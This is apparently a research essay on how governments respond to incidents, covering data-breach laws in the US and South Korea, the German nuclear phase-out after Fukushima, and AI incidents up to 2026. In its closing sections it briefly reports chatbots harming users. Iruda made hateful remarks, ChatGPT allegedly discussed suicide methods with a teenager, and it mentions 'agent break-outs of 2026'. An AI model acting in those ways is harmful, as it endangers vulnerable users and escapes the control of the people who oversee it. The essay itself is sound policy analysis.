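In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that compiled files on Americans and sold them to businesses, disclosed that criminals had obtained some of the files by posing as legitimate customers. Only California had a notification law, so ChoicePoint at first wrote only to Californians, about 35,000 of them. The letters made national news, and officials in other states asked whether the criminals had obtained their residents' data too. ChoicePoint eventually notified some 163,000 people across the country.

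Eight more states had notification laws in force by the end of 2005. Nineteen followed in 2006, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. According to Senator Joe Simitian, these states modelled their laws on California's. All 50 states had one by 2018.

Romanosky and colleagues explain this speed by citing Jack Walker, who wrote in 1969 that legislators are slow to invent a law but quick to copy one that other states have tried. Once a programme seems legitimate, Walker wrote, "it has a momentum of its own". This is the feedback that Pierson requires for path dependence. Romanosky and colleagues also found that states with more identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner, which is consistent with legislators copying their neighbours rather than responding to conditions at home. But the breaches of 2005 alarmed people everywhere, so copying may not be the whole explanation.

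The first breach law became the standard, unlike the company statutes that Kobayashi and Ribstein studied. A business can't avoid a notification law by registering in another state, because the applicable law depends on where the customer lives.

### Why Congress has not replaced the state laws

The wave of breaches in 2005 also prompted bills in Congress. One from that April would have created a national standard and fined companies $50,000 for each day they failed to send notices, according to the UCLA student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2005). Neither that bill nor any later one to create a general notification duty became law.

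The Equifax breach provided the best opportunity for a national notification law. In September 2017 the company, which keeps credit records on most American adults, announced that hackers had taken personal data, and the number of people affected turned out to be about 147 million. Congress responded in 2018 by making it free to freeze a credit file so that lenders can't see it, but it did not pass a notification law. State laws already required Equifax to notify victims, so the breach did not expose the kind of gap that the California break-in had. Pierson's point about timing applies here, because an event that might have led to a national law in 2002 had much less effect once the states had acted.

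The main obstacle in Congress has been disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws. Suppose three states require notice within 30, 45 and 60 days. A federal limit of 45 days that overrode them would give companies one deadline, but people in the strictest state would hear about a breach 15 days later. If the federal limit were only a minimum standard, companies would still have to meet the 30-day deadline where it applied. Consumer groups therefore oppose overriding state laws, and companies have little reason to support a federal law that leaves them in place. In 2009, the privacy group EPIC testified against overriding state laws, arguing that the states had come up with important protections, according to its *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011).

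Companies have also adapted to the differing state laws. A firm with customers across the country can write one notification letter that satisfies the strictest state and send it to everyone, which makes a national law less valuable. In the earlier invented example, a common standard worth 12 units justified replacing five national rules at 2 units each. If the single letter already provides 9 of those units, the remaining 3 do not justify replacing even two rules, which would take 4.

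A patchwork can therefore be as stable as a single law, or more so. No one legislature can repeal it, and each state can fix its own law, so complaints do not build up to the point where Congress has to act. Its details change constantly. In California, the governor vetoed Simitian's amendments three times between 2008 and 2010. The version that passed in 2011 specified what a notification letter must contain and required companies to tell the attorney general too. A 2019 bill proposed a 45-day deadline, but the state had no fixed deadline until 2026, when it got one of 30 days, as Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) reports. Congress has added federal duties to the state ones for health data, critical infrastructure and (through the SEC) listed companies. None of these changes replaced the basic method of making the company report the breach.

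### Whether the letters reduce identity theft

Most states had adopted notification laws before anyone had good evidence of their effects. Romanosky and colleagues counted identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from each of the fifty states in sixteen half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 800 observations. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could use the same difference-in-differences design as the study of mass shootings and gun laws. Their model controls for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as unemployment, income, other fraud and credit freeze laws.

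In the published version, Romanosky and colleagues found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. The estimate in a draft was 5.7 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent, and an earlier draft from 2008 reported no significant effect. Stricter laws were no more effective than weaker ones.

The published abstract gives 6.1 per cent as the fall in identity thefts caused by data breaches, but the complaints cover identity theft of every kind, including thefts that began with a lost wallet. According to the abstract, corporate breaches cause at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts. If the laws affect only those cases, a 6.1 per cent fall in the total means thefts caused by breaches fell by at least 17 per cent.

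Few victims act on breach notification letters. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring, and another study found that 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored such letters.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used synthetic control, which compares each state with an average of other states constructed to match its identity theft record before its law. The difference between the two after the law is the estimated effect. States' first laws reduced reports of identity theft by about 5.6 per cent, close to the earlier result.

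Kesari also looked at particular provisions. Where companies had to notify a state regulator too, reports fell by about 9.6 per cent, and a fixed deadline had a similar effect. A right for victims to sue reduced reports by only 3.4 per cent. In states that made companies send letters even when they judged the risk to be low, reports rose by about 5 per cent. Kesari finds little evidence that the extra letters merely made people more likely to complain. Perhaps people who receive many letters about harmless breaches stop reading them.

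Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed the laws. The effect is hard to measure, because companies that must disclose breaches will appear to have more of them, but the result is compatible with the other findings. The letters seem to help some victims protect themselves, but there is little sign that fear of having to send them has made companies more careful.

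### South Korea's permanent numbers

Every South Korean has a thirteen-digit resident registration number that begins with their date of birth. The government introduced the numbers in 1968 to make infiltrators easier to find, after North Korean commandos tried to kill the president. By the 2000s banks, shops and websites routinely asked for the number to check who their customers were. Almost nobody could change theirs, so a leaked number stayed useful to thieves for the owner's lifetime.

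In 2008 hackers took the data of more than 10 million customers of Auction, an online marketplace. In July 2011 hackers took the data of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by the same company. In January 2014 prosecutors announced that a contractor had copied and sold the records of some 20 million customers of three credit card companies, including Lotte Card.

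After years of debate, parliament passed the Personal Information Protection Act in March 2011, before the Nate theft. It extended data-protection duties from particular sectors to nearly every organisation. From August 2012, websites could not collect identity numbers without specific legal authority. In August 2013, before the card leak came to light, parliament extended this ban to all organisations, with effect a year later.

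The ban on collection limited the data that companies could lose, whereas a notification law lets them hold the data and applies when they lose it. The leaks before 2013 thus changed how South Korea regulated as well as how strictly. The card leak mostly made the existing approach stricter. In 2015, for example, parliament let victims claim up to 3 million won without proving a loss. In 2020 it made the Personal Information Protection Commission, which had had little power of its own, the main enforcement agency.

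### The breaches of 2025

In April 2025 South Korea's largest mobile carrier, SK Telecom, disclosed that hackers had taken SIM card data covering about 23 million subscribers. Breaches at another carrier, KT, and at Lotte Card followed by September. *South Korea vows systemic cybersecurity reset after KT, Lotte Card incidents* (Lee, 2025) reported that the science ministry and the financial regulator promised to re-examine the foundations of security "from scratch" and to replace ad hoc responses with structural safeguards. In November the online retailer Coupang reported a breach that turned out to affect about 37.5 million users.

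The privacy commission fined SK Telecom about $88 million in 2025, then a record. In June 2026 it fined Coupang 624.7 billion won ($409 million), citing poor management of the cryptographic keys that verify users and lax control over access to the data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak*. Coupang maintained that the intruder had kept data from only about 3,000 accounts. The legal maximum is 3 per cent of annual sales, excluding unrelated business. Coupang's sales have averaged about 36 trillion won a year, so the fine was about 1.7 per cent of that.

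On 5 November 2026 a Seoul court rejected Coupang's challenge to a fine related to its data breach. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) put the fine at 423 billion won. This lower figure may cover only the breach, because the commission had also found that Coupang tracked some 11 million members on other websites and apps without proper permission.

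Parliament meanwhile amended the 2011 act. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026 Comparisons* (2026), the amendment makes a company's chief executive explicitly responsible for protecting data, gives its privacy officer more authority and raises the penalties for severe or repeated breaches. Despite talk of starting again, these changes strengthened South Korea's existing approach.

### Telling the victims and punishing the company

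The two countries' rules overlap. Korean companies must tell victims of a breach within 72 hours, while California allows 30 days. American authorities also punish companies. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities.

The two countries penalise different failures most heavily. The Korean commission fined Coupang 624.7 billion won, mainly for its security and its handling of data. It added only 16.8 million won, about $11,000, for four other failings, including not notifying victims and obstructing the investigation, according to 王 (2026), in *Coupang個資外洩案波及3,755萬人，遭韓國重罰逾6,246億韓元*. A company that expects a much larger fine for a leak than for failing to notify victims has a reason to stay silent. The basic state laws in the United States instead penalise failure to notify, and most companies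 that notify victims on time have met their duty under those laws, however badly they guarded the data.

Prescribed safeguards also put the burden on the people best placed to carry it. The law professor Fred Cate, quoted by Romanosky and colleagues, objected that letters are not enough if breaches do real harm, because "We're just shifting the burden to somebody else." South Korea's large breaches of 2025 don't prove that its safeguards failed, since nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without them. No study in either country directly compares notification with prescribed safeguards. Kesari's results favour a mixture, since letters did more good when an official also received one.

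Official penalties can also strain diplomatic relations when the company is foreign. Coupang's parent is an American company, and some American officials and lawmakers complained that the Korean authorities were treating it unfairly. Claims Journal's *Korea Fines Coupang Record $409 Million for Data Breach* (2026) called the dispute a "diplomatic tiff".

### Which rules are locked in

California's law meets the first test, since the legislature could have accepted the mutual funds' proposal to notify the police instead. The second is harder to judge. Identity theft is still common and the letters seem to do some good, so the laws may have lasted because they work. On the third, repeated attempts to replace the fifty state laws have failed over two decades, although the states have amended their own laws many times. Lock-in therefore applies more to having fifty separate laws than to what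 any of them requires. Those failed attempts make this better evidence for the strong claim than the Japanese rules on bitcoin.

South Korea could have relied on notification alone, but nobody has seriously tried to drop the prescriptions and penalties, so there is little evidence about how hard that would be. It also has a patchwork of reporting rules, divided by sector. According to Chambers, one hacking incident can require separate reports under several statutes, with a deadline of 24 hours in one and 72 in another. A proposed framework law on cybersecurity would unify the system, but it has stalled over how much power to give the National Intelligence Service.

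The resident number is the strongest Korean example of path dependence. The government introduced it in response to infiltration from North Korea, but online shops and banks came to depend on it and kept using it as leaks mounted. Since 2017, people harmed by a leak have been able to apply for a new number, and since 2020, newly issued numbers no longer reveal where a person was registered. The government also restricted who could collect the number, but it never replaced the system.

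## Did the incident cause the style, or only reveal it?

A sceptic can say that each government responded to its incident in keeping with how it already governed. After the 2013 attack, a Korean regulator that was used to giving banks orders issued another. Estonia, which already ran much of its government online, organised its specialists after 2007. American states made companies disclose their data breaches, much as American securities law had long made them disclose other bad news. On this view, the incident determined when the rules came but not what they were, and a different incident would have led to much the same rules a few years earlier or later.

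If the sceptic is right, the strong claim fails, because it requires an early choice that could have gone another way. Governments would also have less reason to take care in the months after an incident, since their habits would determine the result anyway.

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) distinguishes *permissive* conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from *productive* conditions, which operate while the constraints are loose and make outcomes differ between countries. The sceptic sees incidents as only ever permissive. The Japanese bitcoin rules suggest that this goes too far, since Mt. Gox influenced their contents more than their timing.

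### Critical antecedents

The political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons stated the sceptic's point more carefully in *Informative Regress* (2010). They call a condition a *critical antecedent* if it existed before the juncture and combined with events during it to send countries in different directions. Most of a country's earlier history does not qualify, but Estonia's pool of computer specialists probably does, because it affected what the government could do once the attacks came.

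An incident can still matter when a critical antecedent shapes its effects. In a volume on critical junctures, James Robinson treats the European colonisation of the Americas as a shock to countries with different institutions (Collier and Munck, 2022, *Introduction*). Britain had a constitutional monarchy while Spain and Portugal had absolute ones, and their colonies developed differently. The difference between the monarchies mattered in the Americas only because colonisation happened.

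But Robinson also traces the difference between the monarchies to the collapse of the Western Roman Empire. Every antecedent has antecedents of its own, so an analyst has to choose where to stop. For regulation, the day of the incident is a sensible place. Anything officials could no longer change by then is an antecedent, and the choices they still had are part of the juncture.

Researchers disagree about how much freedom officials have during a critical juncture. Mahoney, like Capoccia and Kelemen, treats relatively free choice as central to the concept. Collier and Munck report that several contributors to their volume argue against this, and that many scholars would rather establish how much freedom people had in each case. That approach is better here because the four countries differ in how much freedom their officials had.

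### Which options did officials weigh?

Because it is easy to invent stories about what a government might have done instead, Capoccia and Kelemen set strict rules for such stories. The alternative must have been available, and it is most convincing if decision-makers considered it and narrowly rejected it. There must be some theoretical reason to expect that they could have chosen it. Its supposed consequences must also follow soon enough that other things would not have changed in the meantime. Researchers can still study many alternatives under these rules, since archives may hold as much about rejected options as about adopted ones.

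By this standard, the Japanese case is strong, because the ruling party's group recommended leaving bitcoin unregulated. The Californian case is weaker than it first seems, because the final votes on the bill were unanimous, so the mutual funds' proposal was not narrowly defeated. The Korean case is weakest, because there is no record of officials considering logical separation in 2013.

Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a rough measure of how much a juncture mattered. Let P₀ be the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ its probability afterwards. One part of their score is

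(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top line is the jump in probability, and the bottom line falls towards 1 as the outcome becomes certain. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores 0.05. The full score also rises with how long the effect lasts compared with the juncture itself.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula only as a way to make arguments clearer. It does clarify the sceptic's argument that a government responded in character, which means that P₀ was already high and the incident could add little. Suppose that before the 2007 attacks a civilian ministry had an 80 per cent chance of ending up in charge of Estonian cybersecurity, and that after them it had a 90 per cent chance. The attacks would then score only 0.09.

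If one government rejected an option that another adopted, and the two countries were similar enough, the second country's experience shows roughly what would have happened had the first adopted it too. The best opportunity for such a comparison comes when several countries respond to the same shock.

### Fukushima seen from Europe

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. European governments learned of the accident at the same time and had access to the same reports, but responded differently. According to the Asan Institute's *Europe’s responses to Fukushima*, Britain and France remained firm supporters of nuclear power, Italy shelved plans for new plants and Germany called for a phase-out.

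Germany had decided to give up nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. In the autumn of 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by twelve years on average. Within days of the accident in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. That June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023.

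The accident therefore restored a timetable that was nearly a decade old. This supports the sceptic, because the form of the response existed before the shock. But the government had legislated to extend the reactors' lives only a few months earlier, and without Fukushima the extension would probably have lasted at least until another party took office. If the chance of closing every reactor by the early 2020s was 20 per cent in February 2011 and 95 per cent by the summer, the accident scores 0.71. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones will give a high score for the date of the phase-out and a low one for its design.

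*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* distinguishes whether an event was sufficient for an outcome from whether it was necessary. Fukushima was not sufficient to end nuclear power, since Britain and France continued to use it, but it may well have been necessary for Germany's decision to end it when it did. The paper also defines a contingent event as one that the relevant theory, or common sense, does not lead people to expect. By that definition, the German decision was contingent if judged by the government's 2010 policy, but fairly predictable given the law of 2002.

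Dependence on nuclear power also explains only part of the difference between the countries. France got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and could hardly have closed its reactors quickly, but Britain got a smaller share than Germany did and so had less to lose by stopping. Politics probably mattered more. French and American policymakers stressed the differences between their own nuclear industries and Japan's, while Merkel took the accident as a warning because it had happened in a technically advanced country. Two weeks after the accident, her party also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens won their first state premiership.

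Earlier shocks had partly shaped the character that these countries showed in 2011. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* compares Sweden, France and West Germany across three such shocks: the oil embargo of 1973–74, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. France began its huge reactor programme in 1974 in response to the embargo. The German Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Italians voted against it in a referendum the following year. A sceptic who explains the responses of 2011 by national character is therefore partly relying on the effects of older incidents. But the Asan Institute explains Europe's early enthusiasm for nuclear power largely by its lack of natural resources, which no incident caused.

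### What "Policy Shock" found

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by four scholars at Duke University, is the most systematic attempt to compare such responses. It covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. Responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, more disclosure, reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

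*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) mostly studies crises that were followed by new rules, because it asks how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. Its concluding chapter quotes an earlier complaint that the link between crises and regulation has become a "commonplace assertion" that almost nobody examines. The chapter gives Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps brought no significant change in regulation, and the American Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a regulatory change that no crisis preceded.

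*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists the factors that make regulatory change after a crisis significant rather than cosmetic. Severe harm, clear villains and victims, and a run of similar events are features of the incidents, while the government's earlier investment in blocked reforms is a feature of the country. The other two factors, how close the crisis feels and how well people tell its story, are partly features of both. How close a crisis feels depends on distance and on whether people think their own technology and institutions resemble the ones that failed. Fukushima felt closer in Berlin than in Paris, though the two cities are about equally far from it.

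The list therefore provides perhaps half of what the sceptic's argument needs. Severity is also a poor predictor of lasting effects. In the volume on critical junctures, Sidney Tarrow compares the protests of around 1968 in France, Italy and the United States, and finds that they were most explosive in France but left the fewest legacies there.

Balleisen adds that the process often takes a decade or more, because working out what went wrong and writing rules are both slow. The main example is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. If officials need ten years to settle a response, an analyst who studies it after two may mistake an early version for a national style. A slow response also gives a country more time to return to its ordinary habits.

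### Do countries have fixed styles?

The sceptic assumes that each country responds to incidents according to a stable national character. The political scientist David Vogel has supplied evidence for and against this assumption. His *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) described lasting differences between Britain, where officials and firms settled environmental questions informally, and the United States, where they fought over formal rules. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) argued that the United States and Europe had changed places in how strictly they regulated risks to health, safety and the environment. From the 1960s to about 1990, American rules were often stricter. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, for example, well before the European Community did. After 1990, Europe had stricter rules on hormones in beef, genetically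 modified food and industrial chemicals.

Vogel's explanation relies partly on incidents. Mad cow disease, which the British government linked to human deaths in 1996 after years of reassurance, was one of several scandals that damaged Europeans' trust in their regulators. American politics also changed, as Republicans became much more hostile to new environmental rules. If Vogel is right, a country's strictness can change within a generation, so a sceptic cannot treat it as a permanent trait.

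But Vogel's examples are famous disputes, which may be unusual. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener (an editor of *Policy Shock*) and colleagues tested the idea on a random sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and coded the relative strictness of American and European regulation of each one for every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the whole period, but some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European strictness from about 1990, which weakly supports Vogel's account. For individual risks, the most common pattern was no change in which side was stricter.

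This result counts against Vogel's reversal as a general description, though there may still have been a real shift in the disputes that voters notice, which an average over risks can hide. It also counts against the sceptic, because a country that is strict about one risk and lax about another has no single character that could explain its response to an incident. The persistence that Hammitt and colleagues found is specific to particular risks, which is roughly what one would expect if each risk had its own history.

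But their study measures strictness, and a regulatory style also includes who is in charge and which tools they use. A country might become much stricter without changing either, as South Korea did when it raised its fines for data breaches. Neither Vogel's later book nor the random sample rules out stable national habits in choosing tools.

### The four countries again

The table applies the sceptic's question to the main incident in each of the four countries.

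| Incident | What was open | What persisted | What else could explain it | Case for the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, attacks of 2007 | Keeping quiet; leaving the task with the Ministry of Defence | A civilian agency and a habit of disclosure | Early digital government; plans older than the attacks | Moderate for the openness, weak for the institutions |
| South Korea, attack of 2013 | Perhaps logical separation, but no record that officials weighed it | Network separation, which the regulator was still planning to phase out in late 2026 | A regulator used to giving orders | Moderate |
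| Japan, Mt. Gox in 2014 | No regulation; rules against money laundering only | Separation of customers' assets | International standards; a payments reform already under way | Strong for customer protection, weak for the date and the choice of statute |
| United States, California breach of 2002 | Telling only the police | Notification of victims, in fifty separate laws | An older idea; federalism | Fairly strong for the method, weak for the patchwork |

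The incidents best explain particular duties, such as keeping customers' coins separate or writing to victims. They explain much less about who was in charge, which nearly always followed from existing powers. The sceptic is therefore largely right about who was in charge but often wrong about the tools. The four cases give little guidance on strictness, because each country adjusted it repeatedly as later incidents occurred.

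*Europeanizing Cybersecurity* (Birge 2025), an undergraduate thesis based on official documents, found that Estonia adopted EU and NATO cybersecurity standards quickly and centrally, while Sweden moved more slowly and spread the work over many agencies. Sweden never suffered an attack like Estonia's in 2007, so the attack could explain the difference. But Sweden also has an older tradition of independent agencies and joined NATO only in 2024. A comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effects of these other differences.

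### Small numbers and hindsight

Four cases are too few to tell the possible explanations apart. The kind of attack, the lead agency's powers, the country's size and pressure from abroad all vary across the cases, and several combinations of these factors fit every case in the table. The fifty American states add less evidence than their number suggests, because most of them copied California. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that cases stop being independent when later governments can learn from earlier ones.

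David Waldner, another contributor to the volume on critical junctures, points out that a third factor can produce both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Estonia may be an example, since its early move online produced both the targets and the specialists.

Comparing countries that had an incident with those that did not can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose six of ten highly digital countries suffer a major cyberattack, as does one of ten less digital countries. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the digital countries and 20 per cent of the others create a strong cybersecurity agency, whether or not they are attacked. On average, 5 of the 7 attacked countries will have an agency (71 per cent), against 5 of the 13 others (38 per cent). Attacks appear to almost double the chance of an agency although they have no effect. Comparing digital countries only with one another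 removes this false effect, but it requires data on digital countries that were not attacked, which researchers seldom study.

Incidents that led nowhere are neglected in the same way, and all four incidents in the table led to new rules or institutions. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* questions the usual rule against choosing cases by their outcome and asks researchers to state explicitly what their selection allows them to test. Cases chosen by outcome can show how an incident shapes a law, as Balleisen and colleagues intended, but they are poor evidence that incidents usually do so.

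Hindsight also makes events look more certain than they were. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, defends asking how probable a single past event was, although some methodologists say the question makes no sense because the event either happened or did not. Dunning replies that people ask it all the time, and that commanders reviewing a successful mission will want to know whether it nearly failed. Dunning also repeats a warning from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson about long chains of events. If each of three steps has an independent 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence happens about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). At 70 per cent a step, it happens about a third of the time. Someone looking back at a completed sequence sees only steps that succeeded, and can easily conclude that the first one settled the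 outcome.

Increasing returns weaken Lieberson's warning because each step makes the next more likely. But the early steps, where the incident is supposed to matter, remain uncertain. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore ask researchers to reconstruct what people could foresee at the time as well as what followed. That may no longer be possible for network separation unless Korean officials publish their papers from 2013. Researchers studying rules that governments are writing now can still collect the rejected drafts and interview their supporters before anyone knows which choices will last.

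## National responses to AI incidents from 2020 to early 2026

Government responses to harm from AI systems since about 2020 are recent enough that vetoed bills, court challenges and abandoned investigations are easy to find. These often show what a government could have done instead. The main incidents involved mistakes by government systems, misuse of personal data, sexual images, and chatbots that talked with suicidal teenagers. These incidents harmed individuals, whereas the agent break-outs of 2026 mostly affected companies' computers.

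### Mistakes by the state

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and drove tens of thousands of families into debt. From 2013 it used a model that learned from earlier cases to give each application a risk score, which helped officials decide whom to check. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

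In the Dutch benefits affair, a model picked out many of the victims, but the demands for full repayment caused most of the harm. These demands came from a strict reading of benefits law that the highest administrative court had upheld until 2019. Politicians softened the law but also blamed uncontrolled algorithms, though they could have treated the affair as a failure of the law alone. In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. In January 2023 the data-protection authority began to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. It collects warnings from other regulators, reports on risks and helps regulators interpret the rules consistently, but it did not take over their powers. The register and the coordinating role were still in place in 2026.

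Amsterdam and Helsinki had opened registers in September 2020, before the committee's report. In February of that year, a court in The Hague had stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. The scandal probably led the national government to copy the cities and determined how soon it did so. A register relies on each agency to describe its own system honestly, so it might not have stopped the tax authority.

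Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency would conclude that the student had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, send a bill and leave the student to disprove it.

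The Australian government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way for people to challenge them and a body to audit them. An official advisory council had already proposed principles for automated decisions in 2004.

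Three years after the commission's report, Australia still had no such framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead the government's attempt to write one. In September 2026 an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally bar them from automating decisions that call for discretion. A narrower duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies was due to start on 10 December 2026.

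Compensation for robodebt victims has progressed further than reform of the welfare compliance system. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government planned to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax. But in October 2026 it confirmed that it would resume some of its harshest automated welfare penalties. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to apply social security policy correctly, as Brookes reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026). The department promised software changes and better training, while advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

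When the state is at fault, the government has to write rules that restrict its own conduct. Australia's Labor government took little political risk in setting up the inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme its opponents had run, but a strict law on automated decisions would bind its own departments. This may be why the reform is slow. Britain passed no such law after a similar failure. In August 2020 an algorithm that replaced cancelled school exams lowered about 40 per cent of the grades that teachers in England had predicted. The government dropped the results within days, and in 2025 parliament loosened the general restrictions on automated decisions.

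### Privacy authorities and chatbots

Privacy regulators moved faster because they already had powers to use. In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. About 750,000 people talked to it in three weeks. Some made a game of getting it to talk about sex, and it made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. The company withdrew it in January 2021. By then it had emerged that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on private messages that about 600,000 people had given to its other apps, which analysed couples' conversations.

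Much of the public anger in South Korea was about what the chatbot Iruda had said, but the Personal Information Protection Commission had power only over the use of people's private messages to train it. In April 2021 the commission fined Iruda's developer, Scatter Lab, 103.3 million won (about $93,000), and in May it published a checklist for AI developers. No new law on chatbots followed, and Iruda returned in 2022 with different training data.

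On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details. Ten days later Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training and a question about age.

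Some lawyers criticized Italy's order against ChatGPT. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called it thinly reasoned and rushed, and said it missed the basic questions that AI raises for data-protection law. There is unusually good evidence that Italian officials could have acted differently. Every other European Union country applied the same law and knew about the same leak, but none interrupted the service. Their authorities joined Italy in a task force on ChatGPT.

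The order had few lasting legal effects. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026. Italy's own AI law, passed in September 2025, made the government's digital and cybersecurity agencies the main authorities for AI and left the Garante, which had acted first, with its existing role.

The Garante has nevertheless kept using the same method. It restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. According to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026), the violations included poor information for users and a late assessment of the privacy risks, and the Garante criticised the safeguards for minors. The Garante had already restricted another companion chatbot, Replika,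 in February 2023, before the ChatGPT incident, so that incident did not start the practice.

### Sexual images and criminal law

In August 2024, South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were making and trading fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and female soldiers. One channel had about 220,000 members, and most of the suspects the police identified were teenagers. The National Assembly changed the law within about a month. Since October 2024, buying, storing or watching such images has carried up to three years in prison. The maximum sentence for making or distributing them rose from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the person who made an image intended to distribute it.

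South Korea had made sexual deepfakes an offence in 2020, after a scandal in which Telegram users blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos. So when the deepfake crisis of 2024 came, lawmakers tightened an existing criminal law, much as they had tightened the rules on personal data after the card leak of 2014. They concentrated on users, most of whom were within reach of the Korean police, rather than on Telegram, a foreign company that had seldom answered Korean investigators.

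The United States took longer and relied on platforms as well as prosecutors. According to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), 48 states had laws against sharing intimate images without consent by 2023, but Congress repeatedly failed to pass a national one. The SHIELD Act and the DEFIANCE Act stalled in 2023 and 2024. In the autumn of 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey made fake nude images of their classmates, and some of the girls and their mothers went to Washington. The Take It Down Act, introduced in June 2024, passed the House by 409 to 2 and became law in May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

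In passing the Take It Down Act, Congress avoided the dispute over replacing state laws that has blocked a national law on data breaches. The act left state laws in place and added a federal crime and a removal duty, so nobody had to give up a stricter state rule and industry did not stand to lose looser ones. It is less clear whether the act works, and the title of *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* gives some reason for doubt.

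### Teenage deaths and companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him.

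California's legislature considered two bills. Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit. It requires companion chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. When a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them every three hours to take a break and not produce sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

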